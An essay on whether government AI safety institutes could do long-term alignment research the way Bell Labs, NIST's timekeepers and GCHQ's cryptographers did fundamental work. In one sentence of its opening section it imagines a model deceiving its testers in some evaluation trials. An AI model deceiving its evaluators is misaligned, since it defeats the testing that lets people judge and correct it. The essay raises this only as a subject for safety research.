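# Government AI safety institutes as homes for mission-directed fundamental research

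## What Bell Labs provided and what a government would have to match

Mission-directed fundamental research seeks general understanding of questions chosen because a practical goal depends on the answers. The usual example is Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. Physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor in December 1947, and the mathematician Claude Shannon published his theory of communication there in 1948. A telephone network needs good amplifiers and some understanding of how much information a wire can carry. AT&T paid for this work although it had no immediate need for either result.

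Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the safety of advanced AI, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, mostly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. It is less clear whether these institutes, or older bodies such as the US national laboratories, could also do for AI safety what Bell Labs did for telephony.

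The institutes would have to research alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. An evaluation might show that a model deceives its testers in four trials out of a hundred. Alignment researchers try to find out why training produced the deception, whether it will grow or fade in a larger model, and whether a different training method could rule it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that such questions need new science and not just more testing, because the usual training method relies on people to judge a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

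### How Bell Labs worked, and who paid

AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs. Western Electric paid the staff who developed the products it made. AT&T paid for research and systems engineering with money from telephone subscribers' monthly bills, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* describes the arrangement as effectively an "R&D tax" on telephone service and puts Bell Labs' non-military spending in 1974 at over $500 million, about 2 percent of AT&T's gross revenues. People kept using telephone service in good years and bad, so this funding did not depend on the sales of any one product.

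Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became president of Bell Labs in 1951, described the organisation to the Royal Society in London in a lecture printed in 1950. He thought the public heard too much about research and mass production and too little about what joins them, and he called the whole chain "organized creative technology". *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by a colleague, reprints his account of its parts. Research and "fundamental development" supplied new knowledge, materials and methods, and this work had no schedule. Specific development and design worked to a tight schedule on particular systems for Western Electric to manufacture. Systems engineering, with about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff, sat between the two. Its members came from research, development and telephone operations, and they decided which new systems were worth building and what each had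 to achieve.

Kelly gave the Nike anti-aircraft missile as an example of how this fed questions back to research. The systems engineers found that the knowledge for building it already existed, except in one area of radar. Researchers worked on that gap, and full development began only after they had closed it. Kelly said other military projects he knew of had mixed research with development to save time, and had lost time as a result.

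Research proper was a small part of Bell Labs. *Memories* (Noll 2015), by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, puts the staff at over 14,000 in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. By its count, about 6 percent were in the formal Research Area, or some 850 people in 1965. Other insiders give higher shares. The foreword to *Memories* gives 10 percent, and Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, found figures from 7 to 18 percent, depending on the year and the source. Part of the spread must come from how research is defined, since some development departments did their own applied research. Noll puts research spending at about 12 percent of the budget, or roughly 0.3 percent of the Bell System's revenues in the mid-1960s.

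Those researchers had no assigned projects, but they had less freedom than a professor. Gilliam calls this a long leash and a narrow fence. Managers expected a project to relate to the telephone business in some way, and a researcher could not refuse a request for help from the applied side. Pierce, who joined in 1936 with vague instructions to do research on vacuum tubes, hated the freedom at first. He found out what mattered by talking to the people who needed better tubes.

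### What the break-up took away

A federal antitrust case begun in 1974 led to the break-up of the Bell System on 1 January 1984. AT&T lost its local telephone companies, and *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (National Academies, 2006) notes that it also lost the licence fees those companies had paid towards research. In a Physics Today letter headed *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Michael Riordan argued that the old funding had let managers back risky projects with no return for decades, and that after 1984 AT&T had to compete with its former regional companies and newer ones such as MCI.

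A few years after the break-up, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to assess the damage. He combined the figures for the successor laboratories and found that funding and staff had held up well, though he also saw reasons to worry about the future. In 1996 AT&T spun off its manufacturing business, and most of Bell Labs went with it. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* describes a much-criticised overhaul in the 1990s that scaled back fundamental science in favour of applied projects and business objectives. The break-up thus removed the funding guarantee years before basic research was cut. A public institute's current budget is therefore a poor test of whether its research is secure, since Bell Labs would have passed that test in 1986.

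### Five conditions

Bell Labs had stable funding, teams that mixed theory with engineering, insulation from outside pressure, access to the system it studied, and freedom to publish. A government that wants similar research on alignment has to supply the same things by other means.

Bell engineers sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s (Gertner, 2026, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*). Alignment research may not have thirty years, and a public laboratory need not promise them. Its funding is stable enough if a researcher can start a project of five or ten years and reasonably expect to finish it. That requires money that survives a budget round and a change of minister, whether through statute, endowment or long contract. Even at Bell, funding had to be defended. Kelly twice handed AT&T's president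 his resignation because important work lacked funds, and both times he got the money.

Kelly also came to think that postwar electronics was too hard for physicists alone, and he put them in teams with chemists, metallurgists and circuit engineers. Gertner adds that Kelly spread out the departments on the Murray Hill campus so that people would have to walk and would run into each other, but Noll, who worked in those buildings, says it is a myth that the corridors were made long on purpose. The rule about not refusing help probably did more than the architecture. For alignment, a comparable team would include people who can prove things about learning algorithms and people who can train large models and study their internal workings. It would also need someone in the systems engineer's role, who knows both the theory and the deployed systems well enough to say which gap matters most. An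 institute that employs testers and funds theory at universities through grants only partly meets this condition.

The telephone monopoly insulated Bell Labs from commercial pressure. Within the company, Kelly wanted basic research to have its own unit, run by managers who had done research themselves. A government laboratory has no competitors, but ministers can interfere with its work. In 1953 the US Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, moved to dismiss Allen Astin, the director of the Bureau of Standards (the federal measurement laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), because its tests had shown that a commercial battery additive did not work. Kelly sat on the Bureau's statutory advisory committee. According to Pierce, Kelly and the president of the National Academy of Sciences went to see Weeks and persuaded him to reappoint Astin. The Bureau's science was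 sound, but Astin still needed influential allies to keep his job. An institute is insulated if its scientific leaders choose the questions and neither a company nor a politician can punish them for an unwelcome answer.

Bell Labs had ready access to the telephone network because its owner also owned the network. Systems engineers knew the telephone plant in detail, and some staff spent months on rotation at a local telephone company to learn how it worked. A public AI institute starts with much less access. It can download open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone may study. For other models, it depends on the developer, who may grant pre-release access, which lets testers try a model before the public can, or white-box access, which covers the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs. Much alignment research needs white-box access because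 explaining why a model behaves as it does requires examining its internals. The condition holds when researchers can study the systems that matter, including their internals, with enough computing power to make use of that access and on terms that the developer cannot withdraw at will.

Bell scientists published their work, including the transistor, and their papers counted in the yearly merit review. AT&T also licensed its patents for modest fees so that other firms could build on the work. Gertner describes this licensing as part of the bargain that let AT&T keep its monopoly. Complete openness would be wrong for AI safety, since some findings would help an attacker as much as a defender. A reasonable standard is that the institute itself decides what to publish, including results that embarrass a developer or the government, and withholds only specific dangerous details.

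### The case for a public home

One premise of the case is that safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves no less for others and its discoverer cannot easily keep others from using it. A company that works out how to detect deception in a model pays for all of the research, while its rivals' customers share the benefit. Companies will therefore do less of this work than the public would want. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about basic AI research in general in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, a paper for the Computing Research Association. They think that open questions such as how to interpret a model's decisions and how to align its behaviour need long-term public support. The premise is weaker for everyday reliability, since users will leave a model that keeps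 misleading them. It is strongest for general theory and for harms to people who never bought the product.

The next premise is that competition pushes companies to release models before anyone understands them, and that research not tied to a release date loses out. The last is that states can fund work for decades. Taufer and colleagues cite Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work on reinforcement learning, which goes back decades and won them the Turing Award, the chief prize in computing. The National Science Foundation supported that work through grants to Barto. But states that can provide such funding may not do so. Taufer and colleagues also complain that Congress had neither fully authorised nor funded two national programmes of AI research infrastructure.

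Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who soon afterwards chaired the taskforce that grew into the UK institute, made a version of this case in the Financial Times in April 2023. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises what he asked of companies: more investment in alignment research, collaboration instead of competition, and openness to government oversight. He asked more of governments, proposing an international agency modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to research human-level AI. According to a column carried by Today in the Markets, he wanted this agency to end the race between private firms.

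People most often cite OpenAI's Superalignment team as an example of commercial pressure. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work.

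*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said the team never got close to the promised share. According to them, it drew on an ordinary allocation that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said nobody had ever defined how to count the 20 percent, so it could have meant a fifth of the computing power each year, or a little at first and most of it in year four. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

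This is decent evidence of a broken promise, with two complications. First, Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after that, so some of what looks like commercial pressure may have been the aftermath of a boardroom fight, though one source insisted that the trouble went back to the start. Second, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagreed with Leike about method, and answered him with a plan that favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theory about future ones. Even so, Kelly got the money when he threatened to leave over it, whereas Leike left and his team was disbanded.

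### The case for the companies

Even if all of that is right, it supports public funding for alignment research but does not yet justify a government laboratory. Taufer and colleagues want much more federal money for grants and shared computing, but say the government "cannot, and should not, attempt to compete with private industry". The case for a public laboratory also depends on showing that the work requires a standing team with privileged access that scattered grant-holders could never have.

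Sceptics of a public institute can find considerable support in the history of Bell Labs. Gertner thinks its "ultimate secret" was its place inside a company that could carry an idea from theory to a huge manufacturing arm and then into a live network. Pierce said that someone depended on the staff for something and was anxious to get it. In an interview that Gilliam quotes, he called a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations "a terribly sterile idea". On this reading, the AI companies are the heirs of Bell Labs. They have the models, the revenue and the engineers, and a researcher there who finds something useful can try it on a frontier model the same week. A public institute would have to borrow the models and outbid the companies for staff. Taufer and colleagues report that 71 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011.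 And if developers can ignore the institute's findings, it lacks the kind of user Pierce described, who depends on the research and is anxious to get it. The sceptic concludes that the state would do better to fund research elsewhere or to test what the companies build.

AI companies lack AT&T's monopoly. Riordan points out that General Electric and IBM, the other industrial laboratories known for basic research, also depended on monopolies or near-monopolies. Butler (2010), replying to him, agrees that AT&T could justify basic research only while it had no competitors, and adds that it often sat on the results for years. The National Academies likewise count slow adoption among the faults of the old system. Telephone customers paid for that slowness. An owner who can wait would be an advantage in a company whose product might be dangerous, but a developer with several close rivals is not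 in that position. Public regulation secured Bell Labs' revenue, so the lab was not purely a product of private enterprise either. A levy on AI companies, spent on research inside them, would copy Bell's finances more closely than either a ministry's institute or an unregulated firm.

Each side has part of what Bell Labs had. The companies have the systems and the engineers, and a government might offer patience and independence. Governments were running laboratories long before there were AI models to study, but whether a public laboratory actually offers patience and independence, and whether it can get the systems and the people on good enough terms, depends on the particular laboratory.

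## Two discoveries made in government service: atomic clocks and public-key cryptography

Government employees have done research of the Bell Labs kind at least twice. Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) learned to control single atoms through work that began with the agency's duty to keep time, and they published their results. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography while trying to solve the armed forces' problems with cipher keys. Public-key cryptography now underlies most security protocols on the internet, but GCHQ kept its mathematicians' work secret for more than two decades.

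### The duty to keep time

NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards, maintains the standard second for the United States. In 1967 an international body of scientists chose the caesium atom to define the second. Caesium absorbs and emits microwaves at slightly more than 9 billion cycles per second, and a caesium clock counts these cycles.

David Wineland joined the Bureau's Time and Frequency Division in Boulder, Colorado, which then had no accurate caesium clock running, in 1975. He spent his first year and a half helping his colleague David Glaze calibrate a new one, NBS-6. "There was pressure to get the thing operating," he recalls in NIST's *The Person Behind the Nobel Prize*.

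In his Nobel lecture, *Superposition, Entanglement, and Raising Schrödinger's Cat*, Wineland (2012) gives the accuracy of NBS-6 as about 9 parts in 10¹⁴. The speed of the clock's atoms was one obstacle to greater accuracy. At room temperature they moved through the apparatus at around 300 metres per second. Special relativity makes atoms moving at that speed tick slow by about 5 parts in 10¹³, several times the clock's total uncertainty, so the physicists had to correct for it. Cold atoms would have nearly removed the problem, but according to NIST's *Context of a Discovery*, nobody could cool individual atoms and still keep them as a gas.

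Wineland had worked out an idea for this with his mentor Hans Dehmelt just before moving to Boulder. An ion is a charged atom, so electric and magnetic fields can hold it in a trap. It absorbs light only near certain frequencies, and the laser is tuned just below one of them. An ion moving towards the laser meets the light at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren), so it absorbs photons, and their momentum slows it down. An ion moving away absorbs far fewer photons. The ion re-emits the light in all directions, so the recoils from emission cancel on average and don't undo the slowing.

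Helmut Hellwig, Wineland's group leader, found money inside the Bureau to try this, and the Office of Naval Research added seed funding. Wineland, Robert Drullinger and Fred Walls began with an empty room in 1977. By the spring of 1978 they had cooled magnesium ions to about 40 kelvin, or −233 °C. A group in Heidelberg, with Dehmelt visiting, did the same with barium, and the two papers reached *Physical Review Letters* within a day of each other.

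### How an ion clock works

In an ion clock, a laser's oscillations mark time, and the ion serves as the reference that keeps the laser at the right frequency. The mercury clock of Jim Bergquist's group in Boulder goes through the following cycle.

1. An oscillating electric field holds one mercury ion in a vacuum. An ultraviolet laser at 194 nanometres cools the ion, which glows as it absorbs and re-emits the light.
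2. The physicists switch that laser off, because it would disturb the ion's energy levels. They then shine a second laser, at 282 nanometres, on the ion. If its frequency matches a very narrow transition in mercury, the ion will probably jump to a long-lived upper state.
3. They switch the first laser back on. An ion that stayed put glows again, and an ion that jumped remains dark. Ten milliseconds of watching settles the matter almost every time.
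4. One look gives only a yes or a no, so they repeat the cycle many times at slightly different frequencies, find where jumps are most likely, and steer the second laser to that frequency.
5. A device called an optical frequency comb counts the laser's cycles, about a thousand trillion of them per second.

Physicists wanted to use light because its waves divide the second much more finely than caesium's 9 billion cycles. They had no practical way to count light waves until John Hall, Theodor Hänsch and others developed the optical frequency comb. Hall worked at JILA, a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado, and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physics.

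The work took decades to improve timekeeping. The group's first laser-cooled clock, which used beryllium ions and appeared in 1985, was only about as precise as NBS-6. In 2006, 29 years after the empty room, Bergquist and colleagues reported a mercury clock with an uncertainty of 7.2 parts in 10¹⁷. It was the first atomic clock with smaller systematic errors than a caesium clock.

Caesium clocks had improved in the meantime, thanks to a side project at the Bureau's other campus, in Gaithersburg, Maryland. William Phillips arrived there in 1978 to make precision electrical measurements, on the understanding that he could spend some of his time cooling neutral atoms. Rolston, a member of Phillips's group, recounts what followed in *Observation of Atoms Laser-Cooled Below the Doppler Limit*. Theory put the lowest temperature lasers could reach in sodium at 240 microkelvin (millionths of a degree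 above absolute zero), and Steven Chu's group at Bell Labs had measured exactly that. Phillips's team kept getting results that did not fit, so in 1988 they measured the temperature themselves.

They released the atoms and waited for them to cross a probe laser placed above the cloud, since atoms at 240 microkelvin would easily fly up that far. They saw nothing for days, but when they moved the probe below the cloud, they got a strong signal at once. The atoms were at 40 microkelvin, so cold that gravity had turned them round before they reached the probe's original position. Three other methods gave the same temperature, and laboratories around the world, including Chu's new one at Stanford, soon confirmed it. Stray magnetic fields from a pump had probably spoiled the Bell Labs measurement.

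Caesium atoms this cold move so slowly that a clock can toss them a metre upwards and observe them as they rise and fall, for about a hundred times longer than earlier clocks could. NIST put such a "fountain" clock into service in December 1999. Phillips shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics with Chu and the French theorist Claude Cohen-Tannoudji. According to Government Executive's *More Than a Clock Watcher* (2006), he was the first government employee to win it for research done for an agency's mission. Eric Cornell of NIST and Carl Wieman of the University of Colorado used some of Phillips's techniques to make the first Bose-Einstein condensate in 1995, a gas so cold that its atoms share one quantum state. They shared the 2001 prize.

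### From the clock to a quantum logic gate

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer quickly split large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody had such a computer. The theorists Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller heard a talk on the subject at a conference in Boulder that year and then proposed a way to build one from trapped ions.

Their scheme stores one bit in an ion's internal state, either lower or upper. The ion's vibration in the trap can store another, because at very low temperatures it comes in discrete steps. No vibration counts as 0 and one step as 1. A laser pulse tuned slightly off the ion's transition can trade a step of vibration for a change of internal state. Ions in the same trap share their vibrations, so this motion can pass information between them.

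All of this requires an ion that starts out almost perfectly still. Wineland's group had been working towards that since the 1980s, partly to remove the relativistic error from clocks and partly because they wanted to see it done. Within months, Chris Monroe, Wineland and colleagues demonstrated a controlled-NOT gate, which flips one bit only if the other is 1. Engineers could in principle build any logical circuit from such gates. The 1995 experiment stored both bits in a single ion, one in its internal state and the other in its motion. A group in Innsbruck demonstrated the full version between two ions in 2003.

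The work on computing then improved the clocks. Aluminium has a very good clock transition but no convenient one that makes it glow, so nobody could easily tell whether an aluminium ion had made the clock transition. The group trapped a beryllium or magnesium ion, which does glow, beside it. Following Cirac and Zoller, they transferred the aluminium ion's state to the ions' shared vibration and then to the second ion. A single reading was right about 85 percent of the time. Because the reading doesn't change the aluminium ion's state, they could repeat it, which raised the accuracy to 99.94 percent.

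By 2010 the aluminium clock was more accurate than the mercury one. In July 2025 NIST announced that an improved version was the most accurate clock in the world. Neowin's *This is the "Most Accurate Clock in the World" that took 20 years to build* gives its uncertainty as 5.5 parts in 10¹⁹, roughly 160,000 times smaller than that of NBS-6. ScienceAlert reports that it is 41 percent more accurate than the previous record holder.

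### Who paid, who stayed and who protected them

Wineland writes in *David J. Wineland*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, that he spent about a year looking for a university post, but none of the offers came with enough money to start a viable experimental programme. The Bureau gave him a permanent job and funded his early work from its own budget. Military research offices, the defence research agency DARPA and several intelligence agencies later supported the work on quantum information. Stable funding here meant that salaries and the laboratory did not depend on the next grant, and outside money added to this base funding.

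The staff were just as stable. Bergquist, Drullinger, Wayne Itano and John Bollinger spent nearly their entire careers working with Wineland, who stayed until 2017. More than a hundred students, postdocs and visitors also spent time in the group. The group combined physics and engineering to an unusual degree, which Serge Haroche, who shared the 2012 prize with Wineland, singled out as Wineland's strength. It had fewer theorists. Wineland and Itano wrote some of the early theory of laser cooling themselves, but the key ideas about computing came from outside, through the open literature. "We would read theory papers and say, oh yeah, we can do that," Monroe recalls in NIST's *The Nobel Moments*.

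Managers seem to have been the main protection for basic research. When Wineland arrived, the division provided services and did very little basic research, which Hellwig wanted to change. Wineland thanks four successive supervisors and Katharine Gebbie, who was laboratory director when all four NIST laureates won their prizes. In NIST's biography of him, Phillips says nobody told him that laser cooling was outside the Electricity Division's work. The official mission also helped protect the research. Wineland admits that the physics was more fun than the clocks, and that the clocks made the physics easy to justify.

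These accounts may be too favorable, since laureates tend to thank their managers and NIST wrote several of the accounts to celebrate itself. A physicist whose side project Hellwig turned down might remember the division differently. Still, the dates support the laureates' story. The agency kept funding the ion work even though, judged by its clocks alone, the work gave little reason for satisfaction before 2006. It also made Wineland get the caesium clock running before it gave him a laboratory for laser cooling. An AI institute with a backlog of evaluations would likewise have to decide whether its researchers work on those or on fundamental research first.

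### Ellis's impossible idea

Shor's algorithm attracted attention because much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised a cipher that relied on this difficulty.

James Ellis worked in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that provided codes for the government and armed forces. In ordinary encryption, the sender and recipient need the same secret key, which someone has to deliver safely beforehand. If each of a thousand military units wants a private key with every other unit, they need 499,500 keys and must keep replacing them. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing all this material was "a headache for the armed forces" in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he assumed that secret keys had to be shared in advance, because it seemed impossible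 for a recipient to read a message that an eavesdropper could not unless the recipient knew something the eavesdropper did not.

Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Labs report from 1944. Its unnamed author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he had added it himself. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary enciphered messages could also be sent without a shared secret, and within a few minutes he had an argument that they could. He wrote it up in an internal report in January 1970.

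The argument uses three enormous look-up tables, which the eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get another number, x, and sends x openly. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table to get the ciphertext z, which she sends back. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table and reads off p. It is always possible to compile such a third table if the second table never turns two messages into the same ciphertext for a given x.

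An eavesdropper who has seen x and z still lacks k. To find it, he would have to work backwards through the first table, which is infeasible if the table is large and random enough. Public-key encryption was therefore possible in principle. But nobody could build tables of that size, so Ellis needed a calculation that would behave like them. He knew his number theory was too weak to find one, and he left that to others.

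### Cocks's scheme with small numbers

Cocks supplied the calculation in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (20 November 1973). The recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

If P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35. To encrypt the message 2, the sender computes 2³⁵ and divides it by 35. The remainder, 18, is the ciphertext.

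To decrypt it, the recipient needs two further numbers. The first, P′, must leave a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by P and divides by Q − 1. Here P′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which is one more than a multiple of 6. The second, Q′, does the same with the primes swapped. Here Q′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is one more than a multiple of 4. Then:

- 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7.
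- 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5.

Only one number below 35 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and that number is 2, the original message.

The scheme relies on a theorem of Fermat's. Changing a number's exponent by a multiple of 6 doesn't change the remainder when the result is divided by 7, as long as the exponent stays positive. Encryption and decryption together raise the message to the power 35 × 5 = 175, which is 1 + 29 × 6, so the result has the same remainder as the message. The same reasoning works for division by 5, where the exponent can change by multiples of 4, because 35 × 3 = 105, which is 1 + 26 × 4.

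Nobody can find P′ and Q′ this way without knowing P and Q. A small number such as 35 is easy to factor, but large numbers are hard. Cocks estimated that the work for legitimate users grows as roughly the square or cube of the logarithm of N, while an eavesdropper's work grows at least as fast as the fourth root of N. For a number of a hundred digits, legitimate users would need at most about ten million steps, compared with 10²⁵ for an eavesdropper. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so modern keys are much longer.

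Malcolm Williamson, another CESG mathematician, soon found a different method, which works like a box with two padlocks (Williamson, 1974, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*). The sender locks the message by raising it to a secret power, and the recipient adds a second lock with a secret power of his own. The sender then removes her lock, and the recipient removes his. This works because the powers can be applied in any order. The method takes three transmissions, one more than Cocks's.

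Williamson later simplified the idea and wrote up the new version in August 1976. Two people each raise the same public number to a secret power, divide the result by an agreed large number, and send each other the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, divides by the same large number, and keeps the remainder. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as an ordinary key.

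### What secrecy cost

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of the work at GCHQ, publicly proposed public-key cryptography in June of that year and published the same key exchange in November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT released their own factoring-based cipher, RSA, as a memo in April 1977 and published it in a journal in 1978. RSA lets the recipient choose the power that the sender uses, whereas Cocks always used N, though Ellis calls the differences between the two ciphers superficial.

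GCHQ released its account only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). The claim to priority rests on papers the agency had kept secret, and it did not publish Ellis's original 1970 reports until 2016. Diffie nevertheless accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

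The world lost about six years on the basic idea and three and a half on the factoring cipher. The delay was short only because outsiders repeated the work. The larger loss was what other people could have added to it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with creating a field of research and introducing digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Ellis does not claim signatures in his history. He also concedes that his closed community did not anticipate a class of public-key schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman devised, although these turned out to be weak.

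Secrecy also kept away the people best able to find flaws. Williamson wrote that his system was safe only as long as nobody found a good way to solve the eavesdropper's problem. Several hundred ambitious academics will search harder for such a method than a handful of colleagues.

Ellis defends the practice by arguing that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He has a point about conventional military ciphers, but the argument fits his own invention badly, because he designed non-secret encryption to stay safe even if the enemy knew exactly how it worked. Publishing the method would not have exposed messages sent with it, but it would have taught foreign governments a useful technique, which an agency that also reads their messages presumably had reason to avoid. Literary Hub's *Behind the Invention of the Cryptosystem That Revolutionized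 Tech* describes Cocks's idea as simply "filed away", but Ellis declined to discuss applications, so outsiders cannot tell how much use GCHQ made of its head start.

GCHQ fails one of the five conditions, freedom to publish, and does reasonably well on the rest. The work needed salaries and patience but hardly any equipment, and GCHQ did not drop the question in the nearly four years between Ellis's report and Cocks's answer. Ellis understood the practical problem and the mathematicians knew number theory, the mix of skills that Kelly wanted at Bell. The released papers contain no sign that anyone interfered with their choice of questions, though GCHQ decided which papers to release.

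Alignment research would suffer more from such secrecy. An intelligence agency can use a secret cipher itself, but a method for making models honest has no effect until the companies that train models adopt it. The 2026 halt to CAISI's publications therefore reduces transparency and could also keep those companies from using its research.

### Selected successes

These are two famous successes, and the histories leave out the side projects that came to nothing, so nobody can estimate from them how often government research succeeds. They show that it can succeed, much as Ellis's tables showed that his kind of encryption was possible but didn't help anyone build it.

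The four Nobel prizes under one laboratory director are weaker evidence than they might look, because they were not four independent successes. Wineland's early proposal helped inspire Phillips, and Cornell built on Phillips's techniques. It would be fairer to count them as one very productive line of research, plus Hall's comb.

Outsiders also reached several of the same results. Researchers in Heidelberg cooled ions at the same time as those in Boulder, and the American academics caught up with GCHQ within a few years, so the initial discoveries did not have to be made in government. A government home may have mattered more during the two decades that Bergquist and his colleagues spent on a mercury clock that was not yet better than caesium. They had an advantage over alignment researchers, who have no agreed measure of how well anyone understands a model's motives. A clock's error is a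 single number, so even a manager who didn't understand quantum physics could see it shrinking.

Both agencies also owned the systems they studied. NIST built and ran the nation's standard clocks, and CESG supplied the government's codes, so their researchers needed nobody's permission to examine them closely. Ownership mainly helped them find good questions. Wineland knew what limited NBS-6 because he had calibrated it, and Ellis knew about the armed forces' keys because his employer dealt with them. The experiments and mathematics didn't require ownership, since any good laboratory could trap an ion and anyone could multiply primes. Frontier AI models are different because a researcher outside the company cannot make another one to study.

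## US national laboratories, from Bell management of Sandia to frontier AI models

From 1949 to 1993, AT&T also managed Sandia, a US government laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and took no profit. Sandia's engineers design the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, such as fuses and safety switches. Sandia is now one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's largest computers, thousands of scientists with security clearances and, at Los Alamos, the weights of an OpenAI model. So far the laboratories have used AI mainly for science and weapons, and have done much less research on making AI itself safe.

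### Why Truman wrote to AT&T

Sandia began as Z Division of Los Alamos, which turned the physicists' bomb designs into weapons that the armed forces could store and use. Los Alamos asked to give up this work in 1948. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, sent Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs to study Sandia. Kelly advised putting an industrial company in charge. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended AT&T, according to a timeline in Sandia Lab News (2019).

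On 13 May 1949 President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had a chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest" (Truman, 1949). He sent a similar note to Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Labs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* attributes the choice of AT&T to manage Sandia to the company's combined strength in research and manufacturing. A weapon had to go from a physicist's design to many identical units that would still work after years in storage, and the Bell System already did something similar with telephone equipment.

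Wilson had doubts. When Lilienthal and two colleagues visited him on 30 May, he brought up the antitrust suit that the Justice Department had filed against the Bell System that January. The suit sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T, which would have cut the link between research and manufacturing that the commission wanted to use. Wilson also said he would prefer to take neither profit nor fee. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), Sandia's published history of the contract, rightly presents the arrangement as a public service. But a company accused of abusing its monopoly also had good reason to do the government a favour and to avoid making money from atomic bombs.

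Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, which took over the laboratory and its 1,700 University of California employees on 1 November 1949. The contract reimbursed all its costs and gave it as much authority, with as little government control, as the two sides could arrange.

### What Bell management brought, and why it ended

Sandia was hardly a laboratory at first. By mid-1950 much of its effort went into producing and assembling weapons, and its managers did not start shifting the balance towards development until 1952. Bell kept sending Sandia experienced industrial managers. Morgan Sparks, who had built the first practical junction transistor at Bell Labs, was Sandia's president from 1972 to 1981.

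Some of the work that followed resembles Bell's own. In the early 1960s, dust was spoiling tiny mechanical parts for weapons, so the Sandia physicist Willis Whitfield designed a room in which filtered air flows steadily from ceiling to floor and carries the dust away. Electronics makers and hospitals soon copied it. Two decades later, Gordon Osbourn did more fundamental work. Crystals with different atomic spacing normally form defects where they meet, but Osbourn worked out that very thin layers can stretch to fit each other, and that the strain changes their electronic properties in useful ways. He published the theory in 1982, and manufacturers later used strained layers in lasers and transistors.

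The University of California ran the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and they did at least as much basic science, so Bell management was not essential for such work. Sandia's record shows only that a weapons laboratory under industrial managers can leave room for open research.

In May 1992 AT&T announced that it would not renew the contract (Sandia Lab News, 1993). By then the company faced competitors, and managing a weapons laboratory without a fee did little to help it compete. The Energy Department was also pressing its contractors to accept more liability, which was unattractive to a company earning no fee. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company that later became part of Lockheed Martin, beat the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute to a five-year contract. Physics Today (1993) put the laboratory's budget for those years at about $9 billion. Sandia's director,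 Albert Narath, kept his job.

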